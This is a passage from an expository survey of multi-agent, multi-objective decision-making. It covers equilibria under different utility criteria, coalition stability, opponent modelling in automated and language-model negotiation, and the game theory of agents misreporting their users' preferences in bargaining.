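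A shared reward also doesn't show which agent earned it. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem for a team whose weights are known in advance. During training, a program with access to every agent's actions estimates how the team would have done on each objective if only one agent had acted differently.

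Each agent also has its own weights for how much to emphasise each objective as it learns. For example, a van in the city centre might concentrate on speed and one on country roads on fuel, even if the company cares equally about both. The method adjusts these weights according to how learning with them affects the team's later performance. In a simulated environment, it found better sets of trade-offs than the baselines, and the version whose weights change with the situation did best.

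These individual weights are aids to learning and don't describe what any user wants. Only the team's weights determine how well the team has done. Xia and Herrmann don't elicit the team's weights, but the methods from the previous sections could supply them, because there is only one utility function to learn.

### Two commuters and one taxi

In the full version of the survey's example, a second commuter makes the same journey. If both take the taxi, they split the fare and pay 10 each. The shared taxi scores −10w − 10(1 − w) = −10 for each of them, whatever their weight w on cost. As before, a taxi alone scores −10 − 10w and the train −30 + 25w.

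A taxi alone is better than the train only if w is below 4/7, but a shared taxi is better if w is below 0.8. Commuters with w below 4/7 should therefore always take the taxi, and those with w above 0.8 should always take the train. In between, the best choice depends on the other person. These are the scores for w = 0.7:

| | The other takes the taxi | The other takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | −10 | −17 |
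| Train | −12.5 | −12.5 |

More generally, if the other commuter takes the taxi with probability q, the taxi is better when w is below 4/(7 − 2q). For w = 0.7, the taxi is better only when q is above 9/14, or about 0.64.

The other commuter also affects which questions are worth asking. Suppose the agent thinks its user's w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the other commuter always takes the train, the question "a taxi for 20 or the train?" is worth about 3.2 per trip, as before. If the other commuter is about to take the taxi, the same question is worth nothing, because the agent would choose the taxi after either answer. The answer "train" would show only that w is above 4/7, and at the average w in that range, about 0.79, the shared taxi still scores slightly better than the train (−10 against −10.4). The agent should ask about a taxi for 10 instead, though that question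 is worth only 0.5 per trip.

Even an agent that knows its own user perfectly can choose badly. Suppose both commuters have w = 0.7. Sharing the taxi is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone. Both taking the train is also an equilibrium, because switching to a taxi alone would lower a commuter's score from −12.5 to −17. Both commuters would prefer to share the taxi. But an agent that thinks the other commuter is equally likely to take the taxi or the train expects −13.5 from the taxi, so it chooses the train. If both agents reason this way, each user scores 2.5 lower per trip than if they had shared the taxi. Knowing the other commuter's choice in advance would raise such an agent's expected score by 1.25 per trip, but asking its own user another question would not raise it at all.

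Knowing something about the other user's preferences would help too, since someone with w = 0.3 will take the taxi and someone with w = 0.9 the train, whatever the other commuter does. Even a rough idea can be enough. Suppose each agent thinks the other user's w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both agents know this. In the only equilibrium, each agent takes the taxi if its own user's w is below about 0.72. This threshold is consistent because the other commuter then takes the taxi with probability 0.72, and 4/(7 − 2 × 0.72) is again about 0.72. Under this rule, two commuters with w = 0.7 share a taxi.

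### A game without an equilibrium

The two commuters want the same thing, but when users want opposite things, there may be no equilibrium. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players can randomise, but his theorem assumes that the utility of a random strategy is the average utility of its outcomes. This is true for linear utility and under expected scalarised returns (ESR), but it can be false under scalarised expected returns (SER), where the utility function applies to the average outcome.

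*A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two players each pick 0, 1 or 2. If player 1 picks i and player 2 picks j, both receive the reward vector (4 − i − j, i + j). The two rewards always add up to 4, and the picks determine how that total is split. For a vector (x, y), player 1's utility is x² + y², which is highest when one reward is 4 and the other is 0. Player 2's utility is xy, which is highest when the rewards are equal.

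Under SER, only the players' average picks matter. Let a be player 1's average and b player 2's, both between 0 and 2, and let d = a + b − 2. The average reward vector is then (2 − d, 2 + d), and the utilities are

player 1: (2 − d)² + (2 + d)² = 8 + 2d²

player 2: (2 − d)(2 + d) = 4 − d²

Player 2 therefore wants d to be zero, while player 1 wants it as far from zero as possible.

1. Whatever a is, player 2 can make d zero by choosing b = 2 − a. If d is anything else, player 2 gains by switching, so d must be zero in any equilibrium. Player 1 then scores 8.
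2. Whatever b is, player 1 can choose a = 0, which makes d equal to b − 2, or a = 2, which makes it equal to b. These two values are 2 apart, so at least one of them is 1 or more away from zero. Player 1 can therefore always score at least 10.
3. Player 1 thus gains by switching whenever d is zero, and player 2 gains by switching whenever it isn't. There is no equilibrium.

Under ESR, the same game has an equilibrium. Player 1 picks 0 or 2 with equal probability, and player 2 picks 1. Every outcome is then (3, 1) or (1, 3), which is worth 10 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. If player 1 switched to 1, the outcome would be (2, 2), which is worth 8 to player 1. If player 2 switched to 0 or 2, the outcome would be balanced half the time and completely one-sided the other half, giving player 2 an average utility of 2. The same strategies are not stable under SER, because the average outcome is (2,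 2) and player 1 gains by always picking 0.

The researchers also had two learning programs play the game under SER 10,000 times in each of 100 runs. The programs kept cycling through a few combinations without settling. Better preference elicitation would not have helped, because each program already knew its own utility function exactly. Rădulescu concludes that users who disagree strongly may also need a mechanism such as negotiation or a contract to reach a stable outcome.

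Deciding who moves first also ends the cycling, but it favours whoever moves second. If player 1 has to commit to an average pick, player 2 restores the balance, and player 1 scores 8 and player 2 scores 4. If player 2 has to commit, its best choice is an average of 1. Player 1 then moves d to 1 or −1, and player 1 scores 10 and player 2 scores 3. *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (Röpke, 2023) describes experiments in which agents took turns to lead and follow. Self-interested agents ended up alternating between two policies, one for each role.

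### Preferences that guarantee an equilibrium

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* proves that an equilibrium exists under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. A function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two reward vectors is never worse than the worse of the two. Linear utility has this property, and so does player 2's product when the rewards are positive. Player 1's sum of squares does not have it, since (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 16 while their average, (2, 2), is worth 8.

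The proof treats each random strategy as a single action in a larger game with infinitely many actions, and applies an existing theorem about such games. Economists often assume quasiconcave utility because people tend to prefer some of everything to a lot of one thing, so the condition is less restrictive than it sounds. But the result doesn't cover the commuter with two hard limits, whose utility drops suddenly at each limit and so is not continuous.

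Two players can lack an equilibrium even when their tastes are alike and both prefer extremes. In one example, both players' utility is the sum of squares, and each chooses between two actions. The rewards make the first player want the two choices to match and the second want them to differ. In an ordinary game of this kind, both would randomise to be unpredictable, but here randomising lowers a player's own utility. If the second player chooses each action half the time, either action is worth 2.25 to the first player, but an even mixture of the two is worth only 1.125. Neither player is willing to randomise, and for any fixed pair of choices, one of them wants to switch.

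Even if equilibria exist under both SER and ESR, the two criteria may have none in common. However, any SER equilibrium in which no agent randomises is also an equilibrium under ESR, whatever the utility functions.

Users in the same game can also care about different criteria. The paper describes an occasional visitor and an athlete who share a small gym. The visitor judges each visit separately and always prefers the treadmill. The athlete cares about average training, and their utility is the product of the gains in fitness and strength. With the visitor on the treadmill, running gives the athlete (4, 1) and lifting weights gives (1, 4). Each is worth 4, but doing both equally often gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), worth 6.25. An agent that wrongly used ESR for the athlete would rate alternating no higher than doing either exercise alone. Agents therefore need to learn each user's criterion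 as well as their utility function.

### Recommendations from outside

Agents can sometimes do better with a shared signal than by choosing separately. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and privately recommends to each agent its own action. No agent gains by disobeying as long as the others obey. For two commuters with w = 0.7, an app that recommends the taxi to both would be a sufficient signal.

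Under SER, it matters what the players average over. They may judge the average outcome separately for each recommendation they receive, or they may average over all the recommendations. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest that the first approach suits cases where an electricity price lasts an hour or more and household devices decide every ten minutes whether to run.

In the game with picks of 0, 1 and 2, suppose the device always recommends 1 to player 2, and recommends 0 or 2 to player 1 with equal probability. If player 1 judges each recommendation separately, obeying is worth 10 either way, the most player 1 can get while player 2 picks 1. Player 2 always receives the same recommendation, and obeying it gives an average outcome of (2, 2), worth the maximum of 4. Neither player gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium in a game that has no Nash equilibrium.

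In the published example, the device recommends 0 to player 1 three times as often as it recommends 2. This is stable only if players can't randomise, because player 2 could otherwise raise its utility from 3.75 to 4 by mixing 1 and 2. Even if the device recommended 0 and 2 to player 1 equally often, the arrangement would rely on player 2 not knowing what player 1 was told. If player 1 received the same recommendation for weeks, player 2 could notice the one-sided results and compensate.

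If player 1 instead averages over all the recommendations, its average outcome is also (2, 2), and it gains by picking 0 every time. No other device would work either, because player 2 can still restore the balance by ignoring its recommendations, and player 1 can still upset that balance.

Recommendations can also help when ordinary equilibria exist. In a game with three such equilibria, learning programs scored about 15 and 5 with recommendations and 14 and 4.4 without them.

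### Stable outcomes off the Pareto front

An agent that serves a single user can usually consider only the Pareto front. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, tested whether this approach still works with two users. Both receive the same reward vector in this game:

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
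|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes left | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Player 1 goes right | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

In a search for equilibria under SER on a fine grid of strategies and weights, at least one equilibrium was always on the Pareto front when both utility functions were linear. With the function xʷy¹⁻ʷ, which rewards balance according to the weight w, there were some combinations of weights for which none of the equilibria found was on the front.

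This happens, for example, if player 1 has w = 0.05 and player 2 has w = 0.59. In the only equilibrium, player 1 always goes right and player 2 goes left 47.5% of the time, for an average of (1.475, 2.05). If player 1 went left 19% of the time and player 2 went left 40% of the time, the average would be about (1.476, 2.086), which is better on both objectives. But player 1, who cares almost entirely about the second objective, would then gain by always going right.

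An agent that considered only the Pareto front would therefore never find a stable outcome for these two users. The users lose less than 2% on either objective, so the problem here mainly affects the search method. Losses can be much larger in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players end up with −2 when they could have had −1 each.

A binding agreement would solve both problems, because neither player could then switch. Rădulescu and colleagues point out in their survey that agents who must keep their promises can choose outcomes that are better for everyone than any stable one. The agents can compute a coverage set together and negotiate which of its policies to carry out. This works most easily with team rewards, where the agents agree on which policies are dominated.

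### Groups that keep breaking up

Agents that can make binding agreements still have to choose their partners. If the members of each group value that group equally, as when there is only one objective, a stable grouping always exists. The most valuable group forms first, since none of its members can do better elsewhere. The best group among the remaining agents forms next, and so on.

With two objectives this can fail, even if the users are almost identical. The survey reports a theorem that Ayumi Igarashi and Diederik Roijers published in 2017. In their model, all members of a group receive the same reward vector, but each has their own linear utility function. For any number of agents from three upwards, and any limit on how much their weights differ, however small, there is a case with two objectives and no stable grouping. (The survey says "any positive integer", but one or two agents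 can always form a stable grouping.)

The theorem covers two kinds of stability. A grouping is core stable if no set of agents would all be better off forming their own group. It is individually stable if no agent wants to move to another group whose members would all accept the move.

An example with three commuters shows how both can fail. Ann has w = 0.4, Ben has w = 0.5 and Cat has w = 0.6. They can share a car in pairs, and the cost and time depend on who shares. Travelling alone scores −14 or worse for each commuter.

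| Who shares | Cost each | Minutes | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 12 | 12 | Ann −12, Ben −12 |
| Ben and Cat | 11 | 11 | Ben −11, Cat −11 |
| Ann and Cat | 4 | 19 | Ann −13, Cat −10 |

If Ann and Ben share, Ben gains by leaving to join Cat, who would otherwise travel alone. Cat then gains by leaving Ben for Ann, and Ann gains by leaving Cat for Ben, which restores the original pair. Each switch raises the leaver's score by 1, and the person they join always accepts. Rădulescu and colleagues warn that negotiations over contracts could go on like this forever.

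However, small differences in weights give people little reason to switch. In this example, the three gains add up to 15 times the difference between Ann's weight and Cat's, or 15 × 0.2 = 3. If the weights differed by only 0.01, the gains in a similar cycle would add up to 0.15, and at least one of the three people would gain no more than 0.05 by switching. The slight inconvenience of changing partners would probably keep that person from leaving.

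Igarashi and Roijers also found that the problem is less common in practice than one might expect from the theorem. They developed a method for agents whose utility functions are private, though everyone can see what each group would provide. The agents compare two groups at a time, and the method uses their answers to search for a grouping that nobody wants to leave. In their experiments, it found individually stable groupings after a small number of comparisons.

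As with a single user, the agents don't need exact weights. Ann's agent can choose between Ben and Cat if it knows whether her w is below 7/15 (about 0.47). But this threshold matters only while both are willing to share with her. If Ben has already agreed to travel with Cat, asking Ann to compare the two wastes her time.

These results are for linear utility and known rewards. According to the survey, it is unclear whether the approach would work with non-linear utility, or while agents are still learning what each group would provide. Röpke's goals for future research likewise include methods that learn a user's preferences and how to play the game at the same time.

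## How agents estimate each other's utilities

An agent can predict what others will do by counting what they did before. Suppose two commuters have both taken the train for 20 mornings, and one has an agent that knows its user's weight on cost, w = 0.7. From the count, the agent predicts that the other commuter will take the train again, so it keeps choosing the train too, and its user never finds out whether the other commuter would have shared a taxi.

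The agent makes a different prediction if it considers the other commuter's utility. Someone who prefers the train to a taxi alone has a w above 4/7, but anyone with a w below 0.8 would rather share a taxi than take the train. If every w between 4/7 and 1 is equally likely, there is a 53% chance that the other commuter will join once the agent announces that it has booked a taxi. On the first morning, the user's utility is about 0.8 lower on average than if they had taken the train. But if the other commuter joins, the user gains 2.5 on every later trip, which makes up for that loss after one more morning. The agent can predict this change from a utility function but not from the count, which only describes what the other commuter did in one set of circumstances.

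Opponent modelling means estimating another agent's strategy, how it learns, or its utility function from its actions. Researchers use the word "opponent" even when the agents want the same thing. In the usual set-up with several objectives, every agent knows which reward vectors each combination of actions produces and sees the others' actions, but doesn't know their utility functions.

### Anticipating how an opponent will learn

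Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) developed learning programs for this situation in *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*. Two players repeatedly choose actions at the same time, and each tries to get a high utility from its average reward vector, as under scalarised expected returns (SER). As in the previous section's game without an equilibrium, player 1's utility is the sum of the squares of the two average rewards, and player 2's is the product of the two average rewards.

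The simplest program, AC, is an actor-critic learner. Its critic keeps an estimate Q(a) of the average reward vector that follows each of its own actions, and moves this estimate towards the latest reward vector r after every play. Its actor adjusts the probabilities π(a) of the actions:

critic: Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

actor: change π slightly in the direction that most increases u( Σ π(a) Q(a) )

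The learning rate α sets the size of each step. The actor has to control probabilities directly because under SER the best reply may be random even if the opponent never changes, as with the athlete who should alternate between running and lifting weights.

AC treats the opponent as part of its environment. The second program, ACOM, keeps a separate reward vector for each pair of actions. It also estimates the opponent's policy by counting its actions over 100 plays, then improves its own policy against that estimate. Because the opponent is also learning, the estimate can be out of date.

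How an opponent will change its policy depends on its utility. Suppose two players each choose between A and B. The reward vector is (4, 0) if both pick A, (0, 4) if both pick B, and (2, 2) otherwise. If player 1 picks A with probability 0.75 and player 2 with probability 0.5, the average reward vector is (2.5, 1.5). If player 2 raised its probability to 0.6, the average would become (2.7, 1.3). The product of the two rewards would fall from 3.75 to 3.51, so a player 2 whose utility is the product would lower its probability of picking A instead. The sum of their squares would rise from 8.5 to 8.98, so a player 2 whose utility is the sum of squares would raise it. An agent that knows every reward vector and both policies therefore still can't predict which change player 2 will make without knowing its utility.

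The third program, ACOLAM, learns the direction from experience:

1. Estimate the opponent's policy by counting, as ACOM does.
2. Subtract the previous estimate and divide by an assumed learning rate. The result is an estimate of the opponent's last update.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to up to 50 recent updates, with both players' policies at the time as inputs.
4. Use it to predict the opponent's next update, or several in a row.
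5. Improve its own policy against the predicted policy instead of the current one.

Because its own policy is one of the inputs, the program can also predict how the opponent would react if the program behaved differently. It learns the direction in which the opponent's utility function has recently led the opponent to change its policy, but not the function itself. The data are also noisy. In the example above, one update at the learning rate used in the experiments would change player 2's probability by about 0.01, while an estimate from 100 plays (five months for two commuters) is typically off by about 0.05. The Gaussian process therefore has to average over many updates to find a trend.

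### Results in five small games

Rădulescu and colleagues tested their programs on five games, with 30 runs of 3,000 rounds of learning for each pairing.

| Game | Nash equilibria | Utilities there (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | (10, 3) |
| 2 | Two | (17, 4), (13, 6) |
| 3 | Three | (17, 4), (13, 6), (10, 3) |
| 4 | None | The A and B example above |
| 5 | None | The game with picks of 0, 1 and 2 from the previous section |

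In the games with equilibria, nearly all pairings of AC and ACOM reached an equilibrium. These pairings also avoided the third equilibrium of Game 3, which is worse for both players than the other two. The two players in Games 2 and 3 prefer different equilibria. When only one of them modelled its opponent, play shifted clearly towards that player's preferred equilibrium.

Anticipating the opponent's learning added less. ACOLAM behaved just like ACOM when it played against AC or a copy of itself. The two differed only when they played each other in Game 3, where player 1 got its preferred equilibrium more often with ACOLAM than with ACOM.

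A fourth program, LOLAM, also predicts updates with a Gaussian process but has no critic. The researchers compared it with a version given the opponent's policy and true utility function. The two behaved very similarly in all five games, so the predicted updates were an adequate substitute for the private information. Looking further ahead gave LOLAM no advantage. When it played ACOLAM in Game 2, ACOLAM settled on an action sooner, so LOLAM switched to match it.

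In the games without an equilibrium, two AC or ACOM learners ended up with combinations that yield (2, 2), which suits player 2. With two LOLAM learners in Game 5, player 2 kept to the middle action and player 1 switched between the two extremes about equally often. The researchers call this a compromise, and it matches the correlated equilibrium described in the previous section. But that equilibrium is stable only if player 1 evaluates each recommendation separately, and here player 1's utility depends on the average over many plays. So although the learners stopped cycling, player 1 still had a reason to change its strategy.

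These results come from games with two players, two objectives and at most three actions. The researchers suggest that agents could go further and estimate the opponent's utility function, which would show how closely the opponent's interests match their own. Agents in automated negotiation already estimate their opponents' utility functions.

### What offers reveal in a negotiation

In an automated negotiation, two programs usually take turns proposing complete deals until one accepts or time runs out. A deal settles several issues, such as price and delivery date. Most programs model the other side's utility as a weighted sum, with one weight for each issue and a score for each way of settling it. Each offer is evidence of the proposer's weights and scores. People may exchange only about ten offers, but programs can exchange thousands in less than a minute.

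Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, survey the methods for interpreting offers. Many rely on the idea that negotiators give way first on the issues they care about least. Frequency models use this idea in its simplest form:

1. Start with the same weight for every issue.
2. After each new offer, raise the weight of every issue that the other side has left unchanged.
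3. Count how often each option appears in the offers, and score it by its share of the count.
4. Estimate the other side's utility for any deal as the weighted sum of these scores.

Suppose two commuters' agents negotiate a regular shared car. One agent receives five offers from the other, all for departure at 8:00, in which the other agent's user pays 40%, 45%, 45%, 50% and 55% of the fare. Between consecutive offers, the departure time stays the same all four times, and the fare share only once. If each issue's weight starts at 1 and increases by 1 whenever the issue doesn't change, the weights are 5 for time and 2 for fare share, or 0.71 and 0.29 after rescaling to sum to 1. The agent correctly infers that time matters more to the other commuter. But it also infers that this commuter's favourite share is 45%, because 45% appeared most often, although anyone would rather pay 40%.

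The main Bayesian method, which Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov published in 2008, tests complete hypotheses about the other side:

1. List every possible ranking of the issues, combined with a few simple shapes for how utility varies within each issue.
2. Assume that the other side starts with deals that are good for itself and gradually lowers its target.
3. After each offer, work out how good the deal would be for the other side under each hypothesis.
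4. Raise the probability of the hypotheses under which this utility is close to the assumed target, and lower the others.

For step 4, programs often make the likelihood of an offer proportional to exp(−(U − T)²/2σ²), where U is the offer's utility under the hypothesis, T is the target utility, and σ is the typical deviation from the target. Take the fourth offer, 8:00 and 50%, and suppose that a 50% share scores halfway between the best and the worst. The offer's utility to the other commuter is 0.85 if they put a weight of 0.7 on the departure time, and 0.60 if they put a weight of 0.2 on it. With σ = 0.1 and equal prior probabilities, the 0.7 hypothesis has a probability of 0.99 if the target is 0.9, but only 0.04 if the target is 0.6. The same offer can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how fast the agent thinks the other side is conceding. Hindriks and Tykhonov reduce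 the risk of a wrong conclusion by considering several rates of concession at once.

The method also becomes slow as the number of issues grows. With three possible shapes per issue, five issues give 29,160 hypotheses and ten give over 200 billion. A faster version learns the weight and shape of each issue separately.

### How much the models improve deals

An opponent model can be judged by how close its estimates are to the truth or by how good the resulting deals are. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues used the second measure in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*. They took the opponent models out of programs from a yearly competition for negotiating agents and put each one into the same four bidding strategies. At each turn, the strategy chose a target utility for its own side, listed the deals close to that target, and offered the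 one the model rated best for the other side. The programs played 17,920 negotiations against eight opponents in seven scenarios, some with a three-minute limit and others with a limit on the number of rounds. The table gives the average utility of the side using the model.

| What the agent knew about the other side | Limited time | Limited rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Its true utility function | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
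| Frequency model (from the agent HardHeaded) | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| Bayesian model (from the agent IAMhaggler) | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Nothing | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Faster version of Hindriks and Tykhonov's model | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

When time was limited, the frequency model achieved 84% of the possible improvement. It also reduced the deals' average distance to the Pareto front from 0.0059 to 0.0017. Hindriks and Tykhonov's model did worse than using no model under the time limit, but better than using no model when only the number of rounds was limited, so part of its problem was that it was slow. The frequency model did better than Hindriks and Tykhonov's in both cases.

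Even perfect knowledge raised the average by only 0.016, partly because the average includes small scenarios in which a good deal is easy to find anyway. In a travel scenario with 188,160 possible deals, the gain was 0.041. The gain also depended on the opponent. The frequency model gained 0.052 against one tough negotiator and 0.039 against one that made random offers, but less than 0.01 against each of the other six. Against the random negotiator, both Bayesian models in the table did slightly worse than no model, because they assume that the opponent concedes steadily, and this one didn't. The frequency model inferred only that the opponent liked its own offers, which was true.

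Recent work still uses frequency models. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) uses a version that compares blocks of offers instead of single ones, so one unusual offer affects the estimate less. The negotiating agent in *ChargingBoul* (2025) updates a frequency model after every offer and uses it to time its later concessions.

### Why good predictions can fail

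Different utility functions can produce the same behaviour, as in the single-user case described in the section on learning from behaviour. In Games 4 and 5, the two rewards always add up to 4. A player who wants the highest product and one who wants the smaller reward to be as large as possible will both aim for (2, 2), and they will react to the other player in the same way. An agent that has only watched these games can predict either kind of player perfectly in them. But given a choice between (1, 5) and (2, 2), the first kind of player will take (1, 5), whose product is 5 instead of 4, and the second kind will take (2, 2), whose smaller reward is 2 instead of 1.

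The other main problem is that an agent may behave differently if it knows that someone is modelling it. Baarslag and colleagues call the other side's strategy a moving target, because it can change in response to the agent's own offers. In Game 2, the reward vectors are:

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Player 1 picks B | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

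If player 2 picks B with probability m, player 1 gets (4 − 3m, 1 + m) on average from A and (3, 1 + m) from B, so B is better for player 1 once m is above 1/3. Suppose both players have been picking A, which is worth 4 to player 2, and player 2 finds out that player 1 always makes the best reply to player 2's last 100 choices. Player 2 can then pick B 34 times in a row. It gets only (1, 2), worth 2, each time, but then player 1 switches to B and player 2 gets (3, 2), worth 6, from then on.

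Player 1's count was accurate, but it didn't show that player 2 was losing utility by picking B and would have had a reason to give in if player 1 had held out. Player 1 could have worked this out from player 2's utility function. Player 2 said nothing false. The next section covers agents that mislead others about their preferences.

### How well language models read the other side

Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can also learn from what the other side says. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) adds this evidence to the Bayesian method. A language model, GPT-4.1, turns each message into a simple statement, such as "this issue is important". The probability of that statement under each hypothesis is the weight the hypothesis gives to the issue. If the other commuter's agent says that the departure time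 is important, the odds that its weight is 0.7 rather than 0.2 are multiplied by 3.5. The program then multiplies the likelihood of the statement by the likelihood of the offer.

They tested the method on a simulated negotiation among six parties about a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. Each method ran 500 times.

| How the agents estimated preferences | Average squared error of the lead party's estimates | All six parties agreed |
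|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, from offers and messages | 159 | 62% |
| Bayesian, from offers only | 189 | 56% |
| The language model guessed the scores directly | 163 | 32% |
| No explicit estimate | | 37% |

The messages helped, though offers alone led slightly more often (92% against 89%) to a deal that at least five parties, including the two with a veto, could accept. When the language model guessed the scores, the average error was almost the same as with the full method, but there were about half as many complete agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did better because its errors were spread more evenly over the parties. The method assumes that messages are sincere. It also treats a message and an offer as independent evidence, so if an agent proposes 8:00 and then explains that 8:00 is important, the method counts the same preference twice.

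*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models estimate a partner's utilities without such help. Models from two families held 160 negotiations over five issues with known weights, and reached a deal in 96% of them. Afterwards, one model read each transcript from a negotiator's position and named the partner's top priority. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and was barely more confident when right than when wrong. Its estimates of the worst deal the partner would accept were off by 23 points out of 100.

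The researchers then gave the model the same transcripts but changed its own payoffs. It identified the partner's priority correctly 67% of the time when its payoffs matched the partner's and 52% of the time when they were opposed. Since the transcripts were the same, the model was partly projecting its own payoffs onto the partner. A commuter's agent with this bias would be most accurate about people who resemble its user, and would have no way to detect its errors about others.

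The deals were also poor. In each negotiation, both sides wanted the same thing on one issue, but 77% of the deals missed the best option for it. Random deals that both sides would accept did no worse on this issue. Negotiations with more accurate estimates ended in only slightly better deals. The half with the more accurate estimates lost 20.0% of the available joint value, and the other half lost 21.3%.

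*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that knowing the other side's priorities may not be enough. In the study, language models negotiated ten terms of a car sale, and some of them had a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The models' written reasoning showed that they took in this information early. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's utility rose and the seller's fell. The sellers used what they knew to please the buyer and didn't ask for enough in return. The final deal was much more closely related to the first price either side mentioned than to the two sides' real priorities.

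The researchers ran the experiments with Qwen3-235B and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may bargain better. Requiring the models to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer didn't make the final deals more efficient. The simple bidding strategies from the competition study avoid this problem because they first set a target for their own side, then look for the deal that suits the other side best.

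## When agents gain by hiding or misstating preferences

An agent that knows others are estimating its user's utility can try to influence the estimate. Suppose a commuter would pay up to 12 to save 20 minutes, and another commuter's agent asks for this figure. The first commuter's agent can stay silent, disclose part of the truth, such as that the figure is above 5, or lie and say 6. It can also mislead without saying anything, by refusing an offer its user would like.

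Whether revealing a user's preferences helps that user depends on how the other side uses the information. If the agents know both users' preferences, they can find deals that suit both. But the same knowledge also affects how they divide the gain, and an honest agent can end up with a smaller share.

### Misreporting as a game of chicken

Two freelancers, A and B, share a car and a studio and must divide the days of using them. A puts a weight of 0.7 on the car and 0.3 on the studio, and B does the reverse. Each freelancer's utility is the weighted sum of the shares they get. They report their weights to a program, which picks the division that maximizes the product of their reported utilities. If they fail to agree, both get zero. This rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950.

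If both report honestly, A gets the car, B gets the studio, and each has a utility of 0.7. Now suppose A alone reports 0.4 for the car and 0.6 for the studio. A still gets the whole car, because A's reported weight on it is higher than B's. But the car now counts for only 0.4 in A's reported utility, so the program adds a share x of the studio. The product is

(0.4 + 0.6x) × 0.7(1 − x)

which is highest at x = 1/6. A's true utility is 0.7 + 0.3/6 = 0.75, and B's is 0.7 × 5/6, or about 0.58. If B also reverses its report, to 0.6 for the car and 0.4 for the studio, the program gives the studio to A and the car to B, and each gets 0.3.

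| | B is honest | B misreports |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.75 |
| A misreports | 0.75, 0.58 | 0.30, 0.30 |

This is a game of chicken. Each freelancer wants to be the only one to misreport, but if both do it, the result is worse than an equal split of the car and the studio, which would give each of them 0.5. By misreporting, A gains 0.05 if B is honest and loses 0.28 if B misreports too, so A should misreport only if the chance that B does so is below 15%.

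A could gain more by copying B's weights almost exactly. If A reports very slightly more than 0.3 for the car, A gets the car and nearly 2/7 of the studio, worth about 0.79 to A, and B gets 0.5. But if A reports slightly less than 0.3, A appears to be the one who prefers the studio and gets 5/7 of it and none of the car, worth 0.21 to A. To lie safely, A needs an accurate estimate of B's weights. If B's true weight on the car were 0.45, even the milder lie of 0.4 would leave A with 0.27.

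### What bargaining theory predicts

When people divide only one thing, such as money, everyone wants more of it, so they can misreport only their attitude to risk. Suppose two commuters would each pay 20 for a taxi alone, so sharing one saves them 20 in total. One is risk-averse and gets a utility of √x from saving x, while the other's utility equals the amount saved. The Nash solution maximises √x(20 − x), which gives the risk-averse commuter 6.67 and the other 13.33. If the risk-averse commuter pretends not to mind risk, each gets 10.

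Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that if neither side can claim to enjoy risk, claiming to be indifferent to it is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other side reports. Both sides therefore make this claim and split all the money equally. The more risk-averse side gets more than it would if both were honest, and the other side gets less.

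Gómez (*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, 2003) sees no reason why people willing to lie should stop at that limit. Without it, no single report is best whatever the other side reports. The Nash solution guarantees each side at least half of its highest reported utility, so the second commuter could report that 15 is worth only half as much to them as 20. If they commit to that report first, the other commuter can get at most 5. In Gómez's model, the two sides toss a coin for the whole amount if their claims are incompatible. An equilibrium can then give the risk-averse commuter anything from 5 to 10, and whoever commits first chooses the end of this range that gives them more.

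With several goods, agents can also misreport how they value one good against another. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found equilibria in which both sides may lie but the outcome is still efficient. Suppose the two freelancers had equal budgets and bought shares of the car and the studio at prices that balanced supply and demand. Sobel proved that any outcome this market could produce under their true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which they report their utilities.

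For example, both freelancers could report weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Many divisions then tie for the highest product, and in Sobel's game the agents also name a division to break such ties. If both name the car for A and the studio for B, each gets 0.7, as with honest reports. A cannot do better, because B gets at least half of B's reported maximum whatever A reports. A's shares of the car and the studio can therefore add up to at most one, and the best such combination for A is the whole car.

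However, there are many such equilibria. The freelancers could both report the same weight on the car, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and A gets anything from 0.79 down to 0.5 depending on that weight. Agents that don't know each other's preferences have no obvious way to agree on one. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends Sobel's result to larger groups and to public goods, but gives an example with a public good in which the equilibrium is inefficient.

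### Claiming to want what the other side wants

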